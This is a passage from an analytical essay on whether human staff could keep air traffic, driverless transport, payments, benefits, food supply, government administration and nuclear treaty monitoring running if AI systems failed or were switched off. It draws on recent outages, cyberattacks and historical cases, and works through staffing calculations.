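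The backup got everyone on the ground safely, but it did not keep flights running. Stopping suited air travel because most passengers can wait a day. The work also got easier over time, because with no new departures, controllers had fewer aircraft to watch each hour. The United States has more than 500 airports with control towers, according to Associated Press' *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights thousands of miles* (2026), so 3,100 aircraft come to about six landings per airport, although the busiest airports had to take far more.

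A safe stop still depends on people being able to handle the traffic already moving. If an AI one day packed aircraft more tightly than controllers could manage by themselves, they would be left with too many aircraft if it failed. To prevent this, regulators would have to limit traffic to what people could land safely, which would give up some of the benefit of using the AI.

### Spacing aircraft without radar

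Air traffic controllers can keep aircraft flying without radar by using procedural separation, as they still do over oceans and remote areas. Pilots report their position, altitude and time at agreed points, and estimate when they will reach the next one. The controller writes each flight's reports on a paper strip and compares the strips. If two aircraft would come too close, the controller tells one pilot to fly at a different altitude or arrive later.

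Without radar, a controller knows only where each aircraft was at its last report, so aircraft have to be kept much farther apart. A common rule is ten minutes between aircraft on the same route at the same altitude. A jet flying at 480 knots covers 80 nautical miles in that time, while controllers with radar typically need a gap of only five. One altitude on one route can therefore take six aircraft an hour, compared with a theoretical 96 with radar. Controllers never fill a route that tightly even with radar, so the real loss of capacity is smaller but still very large. Climbing aircraft reduce capacity further because they pass through altitudes that others are using.

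The method also needs dependable radio. On November 13 the radios were failing along with the radar, so controllers at the affected centres couldn't have relied on the method. It would work if the system that failed were an AI that only sequences traffic, because controllers would still have radar and radio and could use wider gaps. A controller who has a paper strip for every flight still knows which aircraft are in the air when the screen goes blank, although NPR reports that Bedford mentioned paper slips to Congress among the system's outdated features.

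### Where stopping does harm

Trains also stop by default. When signalling fails, the signals turn red, and staff can then authorise trains to pass them slowly, one at a time. Passengers are usually safer on a stationary train than on one that might hit another, but that changes if the train is stuck in a hot tunnel for hours.

An ambulance service cannot stop safely, because patients get worse while they wait. Its backup has to keep ambulances running, even if that means sending the nearest crew without working out which is best. The authorities can exempt air ambulances from a ground stop, but controllers then need enough working radio and radar to manage their flights.

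How long freight can wait depends on what it is and how much the destination has in store. A parcel can wait, but fresh food spoils and a hospital may hold only a few days' supply of some drugs. Isolated places can tolerate the least delay. Most communities in Alaska have no road connection to the rest of the state, so a village with three days of insulin could get through a five-hour ground stop but would run out during a five-day one. A plan for a long stop therefore needs a list of flights that must continue.

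### When a driverless fleet stops

A driverless car usually slows down and stops when it can't interpret a situation, and hundreds of stopped cars can block the streets that ambulances use. On December 20, 2025, a power failure switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Driverless taxis run by Waymo can treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but some first sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day, but that a spike in these requests had created a backlog. Some cars stood still in traffic, and the company suspended its service.

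The AI was still working, but a correlated failure made many cars need human help at once, and there were only enough staff for an ordinary day. If 500 cars need help at the same time and 20 people each take a minute per car, helping them all takes 25 minutes.

Somebody then has to move the cars that don't restart. If a company has 2,000 cars to collect and 50 people who can each drive or tow one away every half hour, the work would take 20 hours.

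A regulator can also stop a whole fleet on purpose. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise soon halted its driverless service across the country. This is one of the few cases of people switching off an AI-run service for safety. The shutdown did little harm to passengers because they could still take a bus or a taxi with a driver.

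That would change if most of those drivers had found other work. A city where driverless cars make 50,000 trips a day would need 2,500 drivers to make the same trips, at 20 per shift. If only a tenth of the trips are urgent, such as journeys to hospital or to jobs in care homes, 250 drivers could cover those. Many people with ordinary licences could help at first, but their number would shrink if young people stopped learning to drive.

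Lorries are harder to cover because their drivers need a special licence and weeks of training. When a shortage of drivers left petrol stations in Britain without fuel in October 2021, the army sent almost 200 people, about 100 of them drivers. That helped with fuel deliveries when Britain still had hundreds of thousands of lorry drivers, but it would make little difference if driverless lorries carried most of the food and then stopped.

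Some driverless taxis, such as Zoox's, have no steering wheel or pedals, so a licensed driver couldn't take them over. A city that expects to fall back on human drivers would need to keep enough vehicles with manual controls.

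## Could people keep payments and essential goods moving?

Without AI, staff could probably keep paying pensions and benefits for a few months by repeating an earlier payment list, as long as the banks' ordinary computers still worked. Staff could settle only a tiny share of payments between banks by hand. Shops could keep selling food, but with fewer products. The evidence comes from hardware faults, cyberattacks and a bank strike, none of which was an AI failure, although a Microsoft outage in November 2026 took an AI assistant offline along with email.

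### The steps in a payment

A pension payment starts when an agency decides whom it has to pay and how much. The agency authorises the payment, and either the agency or a bank screens it for fraud. Banks then exchange payment instructions and work out what each owes the others, which is called clearing. In settlement, the money moves between the banks' accounts at the central bank. The recipient's bank then credits the recipient's account, and the recipient needs some way to spend the money.

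| Step | Typical role of AI in 2026 | What people could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whom to pay | Reads documents and flags unusual claims at some agencies | Assess new claims slowly, or repeat an old list |
| Authorising | Helps score card purchases | Approve a whole batch at once, and large payments one by one |
| Screening for fraud | Scores payments at many banks and card companies | Check the payments that fixed rules flag |
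| Clearing | Very little | Check the totals, but not sort millions of payments |
| Settling | Very little | Enter a small number of large transfers |
| Reaching the recipient | Answers some customers' questions | Hand out cash or print cheques |

AI's role may grow, as Sandle (2026) describes banks pushing it deeper into their operational workflows in *When banking AI meets cloud failure*. For now, its loss would matter most in fraud screening. *Retail Payment Services 2025*, from Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, reports 4,262 million card payments and bank transfers in a year, or nearly 12 million a day. If fixed rules flagged one in a thousand and each took ten minutes to check, checking them would take about 240 people every day. A whole country could manage that if its banks had kept such rules, as the payments firm in Shelby's example did. A bank without them could cap the size of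 payments and hold large transfers for a day.

Clearing reduces the amount of money that has to move at settlement. If customers of one bank send €10 million to customers of another, who send €9 million back, only €1 million has to move. Norges Bank's *Financial infrastructure 2026* (2026) reports that this kind of netting in the international system for settling currency trades cut the amount banks had to pay in for trades involving Norwegian kroner from 819 billion to 28 billion a day.

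Norway's domestic clearing system has 95 banks, so a clerk who took five minutes to enter each bank's final position could finish in about eight hours, though software would still have to add up the payments first. However, banks now send more payments to the central bank individually, because the clearing system doesn't handle a new message format. The daily average of these individual payments rose from 4,595 in 2024 to 13,577 in 2025. This change had nothing to do with backups, but entering the payments by hand at five minutes each would now take more than 1,100 hours a day instead of about 380.

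### Paying benefits from last month's list

Suppose an agency makes 10 million benefit payments a month and an AI decides each one. If caseworkers took over and needed three minutes per payment, the work would take 500,000 hours a month, which is about 3,600 staff working 140 hours each. If the agency instead repeated last month's payments and reviewed only 2% of cases, it would need about 70 staff.

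The agency avoids this work by accepting some wrong payments. Suppose 1% of recipients stop qualifying each month because they die, move abroad or find a job. The first repeated payment goes to 100,000 people who shouldn't get it, and the sixth to about 600,000. Over six months, 2.1 million of the 60 million payments are wrong, or 3.5%. Staff can reduce the number by reviewing reported deaths and job changes first. If they chose the 2% they review at random, they would miss nearly all the errors.

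Fraud would probably increase too. Some people would not report a new job once they heard that hardly anyone was checking. The agency could recover overpayments later, but it would also be demanding repayment from people who had spent the money in good faith. It should decide beforehand which overpayments it will write off.

New claimants are a bigger problem, because they aren't on the old list and repeating it wouldn't pay them. If another 100,000 people qualify each month and a full assessment takes an hour, the agency needs more than 700 extra staff, ten times as many as it needs to repeat the list. If it instead spent ten minutes confirming each person's identity and paid a flat provisional amount, it would need about 120. A realistic minimum for this agency is therefore about 190 staff, including the 70 who repeat the list.

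Repeating last month's payment works best for pensions, since the amounts seldom change. A benefit that tops up low wages may change every month, and last month's amount could be far too low for someone who has just lost half their hours. Paying an average of recent amounts and providing a hardship fund would help.

Repeating the latest list is also a mistake if the AI has been getting worse without anyone noticing. If it has wrongly removed people since March, June's list will omit them too. The agency needs dated copies that the AI can't alter, and someone with the authority to choose which one to use. Resuming payments is much harder if the agency has lost all its records.

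A delay would do more harm in a society where AI did most paid work and households lived mainly on transfers. Few people would have wages to fall back on, and relatives who might otherwise lend money would be waiting for the same payment. But the transfers could be fairly easy to back up if every adult received the same amount, because the agency would only need to know who was alive and resident, and where to send the money. For 50 million adults, a 2% review would take about 360 staff. People would find it much harder to reproduce payments that an AI had tailored to each household, so a government with such a system should probably set a flat emergency amount in advance.

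### The end of the paper cheque

The United States is giving up one way to deliver benefits when electronic payments fail. The Social Security Administration plans to move all its beneficiaries off paper cheques this year, according to its *Social Security To Fully Transition To Electronic Payments* (2026). A cheque costs $3.07 to print, about 20 times as much as an automated payment, and is 16 times as likely to be lost, stolen, altered or returned. Fox Business' *A big change is coming for Social Security recipients* reports that fewer than 1% of recipients still relied on cheques in September 2025. The agency's *Social Security Transitions to Electronic Payments* (2025) says it has also stopped offering temporary cheques when it processes new claims.

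Replacing cheques with electronic payments saves money, and cheques are only a partial backup because banks still have to clear them. But people without a bank account now get a prepaid card, which depends on the same kind of network as everyone else's payments. Printing 10 million emergency cheques would cost about $31 million at the current price, which is cheap if the alternative is a month without pensions. The Treasury would need enough printing capacity and special paper, as well as up-to-date postal addresses. People who can't switch to electronic payments may request a waiver, which should keep a little of the cheque system in use.

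### Ten hours without euro settlement

On February 27, 2025, T2, the system that settles large euro payments between banks, stopped for about ten hours. The European Central Bank's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* attributes the outage to a storage component that failed at the same moment as its backup. Staff first suspected a damaged database. They feared that switching to the second site would copy the damage there, so they delayed the switch while they checked.

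According to a Reuters reconstruction in TimesLIVE (2025), crisis managers opened an emergency channel at 11:30 a.m. for critical payments, such as foreign-currency deals and the extra collateral that traders must post when prices move against them. Banks had to submit every transaction by hand, and only a few dozen went through. Fifty would be about one in 8,600 of the 431,067 euro payments that T2 settles on an average day, according to the ECB. The channel probably handled a larger share by value, because critical payments may well be larger than the average T2 payment of about €4.5 million.

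All other payments had to wait. Reuters' *ECB fixes outage in multi-trillion-euro payment system* (2025) reported that evening that ordinary customers had not felt the interruption, but they did the next day. TimesLIVE reports that welfare payments were late for more than 15,000 mostly elderly and poor Greeks, and that many salaries and pensions were delayed in Austria. Germany's central bank warned that wages, pensions and benefits could arrive several hours late, according to Business Day (2025).

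The emergency channel protected financial markets first, which was reasonable for a few hours. In an outage of several days, the list of critical payments would have to include pensions. An agency might need only a handful of manual transfers to pay 15,000 people, because it could send each bank one large sum and deliver the list of recipients separately.

Regulators also relaxed the rules on trades that failed to settle. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, found an "important increase" in these failures, and A&O Shearman's *ESMA statement on treatment of settlement fails* (2025) reports that national authorities did not expect the usual fines for those on February 27 and 28. T2 failed again on June 29 and July 6, 2026, because of a software update, but staff fixed the July fault in under an hour, according to PYMNTS's *Europe’s Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week*.

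The 2025 outage came a day before many public-sector workers and pensioners were due to be paid. Alistair Milne, a finance professor at Loughborough, told Reuters that if it had lasted until then, banks would have had to decide whether to credit customers "on the trust that the money will eventually turn up". Making that decision may be the most useful thing people can do when settlement fails, because a bank can make it for a million customers at once. The bank needs a promise from the government or the central bank to cover losses, preferably agreed beforehand.

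A strike closed Ireland's main banks from May to November 1970, and people kept paying each other with cheques that nobody could clear. The economist Antoin Murphy argued in *Money in an Economy Without Banks* (1978) that this worked because shopkeepers and publicans knew their customers well enough to judge whose cheques were good. Staff at a supermarket with self-service tills don't know their customers that well, and many people no longer own a chequebook.

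### Buying food while the network is down

Sweden has prepared a more modern way to pay on trust. Since July 1, 2026, most adults have been able to use their cards to buy food, medicine and fuel during a data outage, according to *Offline card payments* (2026) from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank. The Riksbank negotiated the arrangement with banks, card companies and shops.

The Riksbank's *Offline payments* explains how offline card payments work. The customer puts the card in the terminal and enters the PIN. The chip then approves the purchase without contacting the bank, provided it is below a certain amount. The terminal stores the payment and sends it when the connection returns, and the shop doesn't get its money until then. The agreement covers disruptions of up to seven days.

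Since the bank can't run its usual checks, some customers may spend money they don't have. The limit on the amount keeps the loss small, so the arrangement would also help if a bank had to switch off the AI that screens its card payments. But the shop and its terminal still need electricity, and a small shop may struggle to pay its suppliers after a week without income.

Relying on phones to pay is a weak point, because the Swedish system requires a physical card and a PIN. In Norway, phones accounted for 37% of shop payments in March 2026, according to Norges Bank. People who always pay by phone may leave their cards at home or forget the PIN. The bank therefore advises people to use the chip and PIN regularly, which also updates the information on the card.

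Norway's domestic card system, BankAxept, has an offline mode in which customers can use a signature and identity document instead of a PIN. The bank that issued the card has to manually authorise purchases over 2,500 kroner. If each approval takes two minutes, one employee can approve 30 purchases an hour, so a national outage would quickly overwhelm a small team.

BankAxept's card backup also disables cash withdrawals in shops while it is on. Norwegians now withdraw cash more often in shops than from machines, and about 1,450 grocery shops offer the service. Customers can still buy food by card, but they lose a major source of cash when they might want some. Norges Bank calls this a weakness.

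Cash makes up only about 3% of payments in Norwegian shops. Customers have a legal right to pay with it, but a shop that normally serves 30 cash customers a day would soon run out of change if 500 turned up. Households would also need to have cash already. In Norges Bank's survey, 42% of people had set cash aside for emergencies, typically 2,000 kroner. The Riksbank's *New recommendations for public payment preparedness* advises Swedes to keep 1,000 kronor per adult at home. Capital Business' *Sweden's central bank urges households to keep cash reserves amid global uncertainty* (2026) says that this amount reflects typical spending on food and that just over 40% of households already kept that much.

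Cash works as a backup only if shops accept it. Aino Bunge (2026), the Riksbank's first deputy governor, welcomed a Swedish government bill that would let people pay cash for certain essential goods.

### Trading by telephone

On November 12, 2026, Microsoft's Outlook, Teams and Copilot services began to fail, and the trouble continued the next day. Microsoft linked the outage to an earlier network upgrade whose effects appeared after a later change, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Outage Delays Trade Checks and Settlement Work at Banks* (2026). Although Copilot is an AI assistant, AI didn't cause the outage.

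Traders went back to the phone, and some Japanese desks used fax machines, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng Finance (2026), which summarised Bloomberg's reporting. A bond strategist in Tokyo said that trades were going through almost normally, but the written confirmations of their details were piling up and delaying settlement. A Singapore trader said that a task usually done with a one-second email might now need a call of several minutes. Trades that involve many documents were also disrupted. Risk.net's *Microsoft outage disrupts structured notes trading* (2026) describes term sheets and confirmations stuck in outboxes.

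This is mild evidence in favour of human backups. Markets stayed calm and the traders coped, but their phones, trading platforms and payment systems still worked. Some banks in Singapore couldn't complete financing deals, and a London broker expected institutions to trade less until automatic processing returned.

A queue of unconfirmed trades gets dangerous if it keeps growing. Suppose a bank makes 100 trades an hour and its staff can confirm 20 an hour by phone. After an eight-hour day, 640 trades are unconfirmed. The staff would need four more days to clear them, even if the bank made no new trades. Some trades will contain mistakes in the price or amount, and the longer these go unnoticed, the more the bank may lose on them.

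At that point it is better to suspend trading, since most people can wait a few days to buy or sell shares. American brokers, who still did much of their processing on paper, fell so far behind in 1968 that the New York Stock Exchange closed on Wednesdays from June to December to let clerks catch up. Suspension also makes sense if AI systems set most prices and nobody trusts them any more.

A bank that can't renew an overnight loan may be unable to make its own payments the next morning, so a central bank that closes the markets should extend existing loans or lend the money itself. Closing the markets also stops investors who urgently need cash from selling their assets. The November outage didn't justify a closure, since trades were still going through and the backlog lasted only days.

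### Ordering groceries with a pencil

A supermarket's stock system records each sale at the till and subtracts it from the stock. It then forecasts how much the shop will sell before the following delivery and calculates an order:

order = forecast sales + safety stock − stock in the shop − goods already on their way

If a shop expects to sell 200 loaves, wants 50 spare, has 130 and has none on order, it orders 120. AI mainly improves the sales forecast, for example by taking account of the weather. A manager can use last week's sales instead, but will waste bread or run out a little more often.

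The number of products is a bigger obstacle. At 30 seconds each, ordering 20,000 products by hand would take 167 hours, while ordering 300 basic ones would take two and a half hours. A manual backup for a supermarket therefore starts with a short list of products. The depot needs a plan too, because staff rely on its computers to find each pallet and to know which lorry should take it. In a warehouse where automatic cranes fetch the pallets, people may not be able to reach the food.

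On September 29, 2025, ransomware disabled the order and shipping systems of the Japanese brewer Asahi. Asahi's six Japanese breweries were making beer again by October 2, but staff had to process orders with pen, paper and fax, and couldn't organise deliveries at the usual pace. At first they could ship only some products, and the company didn't start taking electronic orders again until December. Customers turned to other brewers, which then limited some of their own shipments.

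British grocers had similar trouble that spring. After a cyberattack in April, Marks & Spencer reported gaps on its food shelves and extra waste from working manually. It expected to lose about £300 million in profit, including the cost of halting online clothing sales. The Co-op, which was also attacked, sent double or triple amounts of the available supplies to shops serving remote communities. This was a sensible way to ration, and it required only a list of the shops whose customers couldn't shop elsewhere.

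### Rationing by list or coupon

If goods stay scarce, shops can start by limiting each customer to, say, two loaves of bread. This takes almost no administration, but people with time and a car can get around the limit by visiting several shops.

A customer list prevents that. Each household registers with one shop, which ticks off its purchases. The wholesaler multiplies the ration by the number of registered customers, so nobody needs to forecast demand. A shop with 2,000 customers and a weekly ration of 200 grams of butter gets 400 kilograms a week. But people can't shop elsewhere, and officials have to update the lists for births, deaths and house moves.

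Coupons give people more freedom. The customer hands one over with the payment, and the shop passes the coupons to its wholesaler to get new stock. But if 20 million people each use five coupons a week and a clerk can count 2,000 an hour, counting them once takes 1,250 full-time staff. More staff have to issue coupon books, replace lost ones and look for forgeries.

Britain combined both methods during the Second World War, with ration books and registration at particular shops. The Ministry of Food ran more than 1,000 local food offices and employed about 50,000 people at its peak. Officials began planning in 1936, more than three years before food rationing started. A government that began planning rationing only after its AI failed would probably be too late to help with the first shortages.

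Rationing is worth this effort if food is so scarce that higher prices would leave some people hungry. If there is plenty of food and only the payment system has failed, letting shops sell on credit with a government guarantee would be easier. A dated list of residents would help with both rations and emergency benefit payments, so a country might want to keep a printed copy in every town.

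## Could people keep government running and treaties enforced?

Ministers, judges and treaty inspectors would keep their legal powers if an AI failed, but they might lack the records, analysis and staff to use them. A government could probably do its most urgent work on paper for some weeks, and nuclear inspectors could keep working more slowly. The best evidence comes from a fire at a South Korean data centre and a cyberattack on Costa Rica. Neither was an AI failure, so both mainly show how officials cope without ordinary computers.

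### Authority without administration

Suppose a trade minister can refuse export licences for goods with military uses and gets 500 applications a week. An AI identifies each buyer, compares the goods with a control list and drafts a recommendation, which an official then spends six minutes reading. The reading takes 50 hours a week, little more than one full-time job. If the AI stops and an analyst needs four hours to prepare each file, the preparation takes 2,000 hours a week, or 50 full-time staff.

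The minister can still legally sign all 500 licences unread, but a minister who can't check the recommendations has little real control over the decisions. This is a small example of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

### What continuity plans cover

Governments have planned for decades how to keep working after a nuclear attack or a natural disaster. In the United States, FEMA's *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024), from the federal emergency management agency, sets minimum requirements for the executive branch. Each agency has to identify its essential functions and prepare several kinds of protection:

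- Orders of succession list at least three positions whose holders can take over from a leader.
- Delegations of authority state in writing what a stand-in may decide, and when that power begins and ends.
- Alternate sites give selected staff somewhere else to work. They must have the essential functions running within 12 hours and may stay for up to 30 days.
- Devolution hands both authority and work to a team at a distant site if headquarters can't function.
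- An essential records programme keeps copies of emergency plans, payroll files and similar documents in several places.

The White House's *Executive Order on the Partial Revocation of Executive Order 13961* (2025) refers to a newer National Continuity Policy, dated January 19, 2025, so some details may have changed.

FEMA warns agencies that a plan for restoring computers is not a continuity plan, because it doesn't cover how they will do their work until the computers are back. The same is true of a plan for restoring AI. However, most of the measures above replace a missing person or building. After an AI failure, the minister may be healthy and at work but have no analysis to act on. A successor would have the same problem, and the team at the distant site probably uses the same AI.

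Meeting the 12-hour deadline also depends on staff already knowing how to do the work. FEMA's sample appointment letter lists expertise in the essential functions as one reason for choosing someone, but after years of automation an agency may have nobody with that expertise. Its records may also be incomplete if nobody wrote down how the AI weighed difficult cases.

An agency could easily fix part of this by changing its delegations to let junior officials decide routine cases themselves when an AI is lost. In the licensing example, suppose 400 of the 500 applications are for low-risk goods, and an analyst with a checklist can approve each of those in half an hour. The weekly work then falls from 2,000 hours to 600, which 15 staff could do.

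### The fire in Daejeon

On the evening of September 26, 2025, workers were moving 384 lithium-ion battery packs to the basement of a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, as a precaution against fire. The batteries caught fire during the move. They were about 60 centimetres from the servers, so firefighters used water sparingly, and the fire burned for 22 hours, according to The Korea Times' *Network outage forces gov't services to turn to paper documents* (2025).

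The fire destroyed 96 computer systems, and staff shut down another 551 to protect them from the heat (BEST Magazine, *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*). The government later raised the total from 647 to 709. More than a third of its roughly 1,600 systems were at this one site (Lee, 2025, *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*). Only 28 of the 647 had a standby server, and none of the 96 destroyed systems did, according to figures from a member of parliament cited in The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025).

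On Monday morning, people went to community centres for documents they normally got online. At one centre in Seoul, an official looked up which services were still down and wrote them on sticky notes. The Justice Ministry waived its 2,000-won fee for nine kinds of immigration document issued in person, according to its notice, *Temporary Waiver of Offline Issuance Fees for Immigration Documents*. The fire also disrupted postal deliveries, mobile identity cards and reservations for cremations.

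Officials had more trouble sending documents to one another. The Asia Business Daily's *Fire at National Information Resources Service Paralyzes Systems* describes an official who collected handwritten signatures from the drafter, the reviewer and the final approver, then realised that nobody knew the recipient's fax number. Email also failed for a time, so officials used private messaging apps.

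The worst loss was G-Drive, a shared drive where officials stored their working files. Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire* reports that the drive had 125,000 users and held 858 terabytes, and that it had no backup, allegedly because it was too large. Officials circulated instructions for recovering documents from temporary folders on their own computers, and one found thousands of files that way. Another ministry still had full legal power to make enforcement rules, but an official there said that staff had to start work on them again because the materials for a legislative notice had disappeared.

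The government at first expected to restore the 96 destroyed systems in about four weeks. It had restored about 11% of all the systems by Monday evening and half after 21 days, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident*. The last systems were restored on December 29, and the government announced full restoration the next day, 95 days after the fire, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*.

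These figures suggest that AI switched off on purpose could be slow to restore. If the fire destroyed 96 of the 709 systems and about 355 were still down after three weeks, then at least 250 of those still down had not been destroyed. The precautionary shutdown took minutes or hours to order and weeks to reverse.

The country's officials coped partly because they still knew their jobs and had lost only their tools. But many had never worked on paper. In February 2026, about 19,000 Seoul city officials in 720 departments practised doing so for three days, according to The Korea Times' *After data center fire, Seoul officials go back to basics* (2026). They followed a manual the city had issued a month after the fire. It explains how to draft, approve, file and deliver documents on paper, number them, keep a log and enter everything into the computer afterwards. The numbering and the log matter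 because a permit may be worthless if nobody can later prove that the city issued it.

Eom Seo-hee, a 30-year-old official, had never seen handwritten paperwork before the drill but found that following the manual took less time than expected. That is encouraging, but the drill was easier than the real event. Eom received forms by email, printed them, filled them in by hand and emailed back scans, whereas the fire had disrupted email and destroyed the shared files. The drill also tested how officials move documents, not whether they could decide a case that an AI normally decides.

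### Costa Rica's customs and salaries

In April 2022, the criminal group Conti attacked Costa Rica's Finance Ministry with ransomware and disabled its online tax and customs systems. The attackers targeted 27 public institutions, according to Cyber Law Toolkit's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*. The Record's *Costa Rica's new president declares state of emergency after Conti ransomware attack* (2022) reports that the government refused to pay a reported ransom of $10 million and that the new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency in May.

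Reed (2022) wrote on an IBM blog that the logistics of importing and exporting collapsed. Customs work is simple enough to do by hand, since an officer looks up the tariff rate and multiplies it by the value of the goods, but it takes many officers. If a country gets 2,000 declarations a day and each takes 20 minutes on paper, officers need 667 hours a day, or about 83 people working eight-hour shifts. It is quicker to release ordinary goods at once if the importer's bank guarantees the duty, and calculate the exact amount later. Officers can then spend their time on medicines, food and suspicious cargo.

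The attack also stopped automatic salary payments. The Treasury told civil servants that it couldn't pay them on time and they would have to apply for their salaries by email or on paper. The workarounds led to mistakes. Costa Rica's Ministry of Health audited how it recovered overpaid salaries between April and December 2022, and the trade ministry, COMEX (2023), audited its emergency payroll procedure. An office that pays people by hand therefore needs a record of every payment and the reason for it, or it may spend months working out who owes what.

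Paper also can't replace lost records. The government spent $25 million recovering data after this attack and a later one on the social security agency, according to QCostarica's *Costa Rica did not pay hackers, rather millions to restore data*, but some patients' clinical records were permanently lost.

### Taxes, courts and elections on paper

A tax authority can go without detailed assessments for a few months. Employers in many countries deduct income tax from wages and could keep sending it to the government. Self-employed people and companies could pay the same instalment as last year and settle the difference later, much as an agency can repeat last month's benefit payments. The authority would need a list of taxpayers, their last assessments and a working bank account. Refunds are the riskiest part because a fraudster who gets a large one may vanish. Staff could pay small refunds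 and hold large ones until someone has checked them.

Courts need even less equipment. A judge can hold a hearing with a paper file, a printed copy of the relevant law, a calendar and a clerk who records filings and decisions. If police bring 60 people into custody each day and each first hearing takes 20 minutes, three or four judges can hear them all. Most civil cases can wait, but someone with legal authority has to extend filing deadlines, or people may lose their rights because of the outage.

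If AI makes it cheap to sue, and courts use AI to keep up, a court might receive five times as many cases as its judges could handle without it. If the AI became unavailable, judges would have to select cases by urgency. They would also have to write their own reasons for each decision, a skill that may fade in judges who have spent years approving AI drafts.

Places that vote on paper already have a good human backup for elections, because officials can count the ballots by hand, as Germany does in its federal elections. If a team of four counts 400 ballots an hour, 1,000 people can count a million ballots for one contest in ten hours. Polling stations also need a printed list of voters.

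Where machines count the paper ballots, people can check the result without recounting everything. In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw ballots at random and read them by hand until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never gets strong enough, they count all the ballots by hand. For a two-candidate race, the average number they need to read, if the reported result is right, is roughly

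n = 2 ln(1/α) / m²

where m is the winner's margin as a share of the votes and α is the highest acceptable chance of confirming a wrong winner. With α at 5% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is about 600 ballots. With a margin of 2 points it is about 15,000. The number hardly depends on the size of the electorate, so even a national audit can be fairly small unless the race is close.

The method works because voters mark a record that the counting machine can't secretly change. Other offices could copy this by keeping each application as the applicant sent it wherever an AI makes the decision. Staff could then check a random sample of decisions against the originals in normal times, and start again from the originals after a failure.

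### What machines and people do for a treaty

Enforcing a treaty has four stages: monitoring what the parties do, judging whether it breaks the rules, deciding on a response and carrying it out. The table uses nuclear safeguards as its example. These are inspections that check whether countries divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out most of them.

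| Stage | Who does it | What AI does or could do | What people could do without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | IAEA inspectors and analysts | Sifts camera footage, satellite images and published information | Visit sites, check seals and review footage slowly |
| Judging compliance | IAEA staff, then its board of member states | Could summarise evidence | Compare inspectors' findings with each state's declarations |
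| Deciding on a response | The board, the UN Security Council or individual governments | Could forecast the effects of sanctions | Negotiate, with less analysis |
| Carrying it out | Customs officers, banks and licensing offices | Could flag suspicious trade | Check the riskiest shipments and payments |

So far, AI matters to treaty enforcement mostly for monitoring. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, a summary of a January 2025 workshop, finds that AI already helps review surveillance footage and pick out relevant public information, but can't replace inspectors and analysts or recommend conclusions.

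The European Union's own nuclear inspectors now have a tool that flags camera footage in which something relevant may have happened. It cut the events that people had to review closely from 700 in six months to 11, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (*How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?*, 2026). Suppose those 700 events came from one site and each took ten minutes to review. Without the tool, 100 such sites would need about 11,700 hours of review every six months, enough for 13 full-time staff. With it, one person could do the work in about five weeks. Keeping all 13 staff as a backup would be affordable, but a manager would be tempted to cut 12 of the jobs.

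Reviewers can leave the footage for a while because the cameras record it, but how long depends on the material. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month if the material is nearly ready for use, and within a year for low-enriched uranium. Reviewers should therefore start with the most dangerous material. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) expects the increasing volume of surveillance data to keep straining the agency's resources.

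The network that detects nuclear tests depends more heavily on automation. Its stations record vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the sea and air, and radioactive particles. Computers in Vienna match signals from different stations and produce a first list of possible events within an hour and a third, fuller list within six hours. Analysts then examine every event on that third list, deleting false ones, separating events that the software merged, and adding some that it missed. Member states decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. The network already operates, although the test-ban treaty has not entered into force.

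Since January 2018, the analysts have also used a machine-learning program that suggests events the older software missed. Over the next 1,200 days, they recorded about 134 events a day, about seven more than before. Losing the program would therefore reduce coverage only slightly, as long as the older software kept running. If all the automatic matching stopped, analysts would have to compare signals from many stations by hand. They could probably still find a large explosion, but they might miss a small one, which is what a country that wanted to cheat would choose.

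Carrying out a response depends on ordinary administration. Sanctions that a country has voted for achieve little if its licensing office can't tell which shipments to stop. When the Daejeon fire halted South Korea's system for controlling exports of strategic goods, officials reviewed exports by hand, fax and email, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Delays in Strategic Goods Export Reviews and Trade Administration*.

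### Why a gap in monitoring is dangerous

Unlike a town switching its pumps to manual control, a treaty body needs other parties to accept its manual method. Otherwise, a country accused of cheating can reject the evidence. People already have doubts about the IAEA's use of AI. According to Citizen Portal, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, denied that it blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform" and said that its inspectors draw the conclusions. The parties should therefore agree on the manual method in advance and test it together on old data whose correct interpretation they already know.

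Staff are hard to replace too. About 275 of the roughly 870 people in the IAEA's safeguards department regularly inspect sites. New inspectors need months of courses and then years of experience to notice, for example, that a pipe doesn't match the plant's drawings. A government can refuse to admit a particular inspector, so the agency can't count on borrowing a relief team in an emergency. It could keep a list of retired inspectors whom governments have already approved.

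Even a short gap in monitoring may make countries suspicious. Suppose one country thinks there is a 5% chance that another is cheating, and normal monitoring would catch a cheat 90% of the time. If the monitoring finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.5%. If an improvised substitute that catches a cheat only 30% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 3.6%, which is seven times as high. The weaker method also makes cheating more tempting. If the penalty for getting caught is twice as large as the gain from cheating, a country would expect to lose by cheating when the risk of detection is 90%, but to gain when it is 30%.

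Treaty monitoring may not resume once it stops. The United States and Russia suspended inspections under New START, the treaty that limited their long-range nuclear weapons, in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Inspections never resumed because relations had broken down by the time inspectors could travel again, and the treaty expired in February 2026. An AI failure could give a reluctant government the same opportunity to keep inspectors out.

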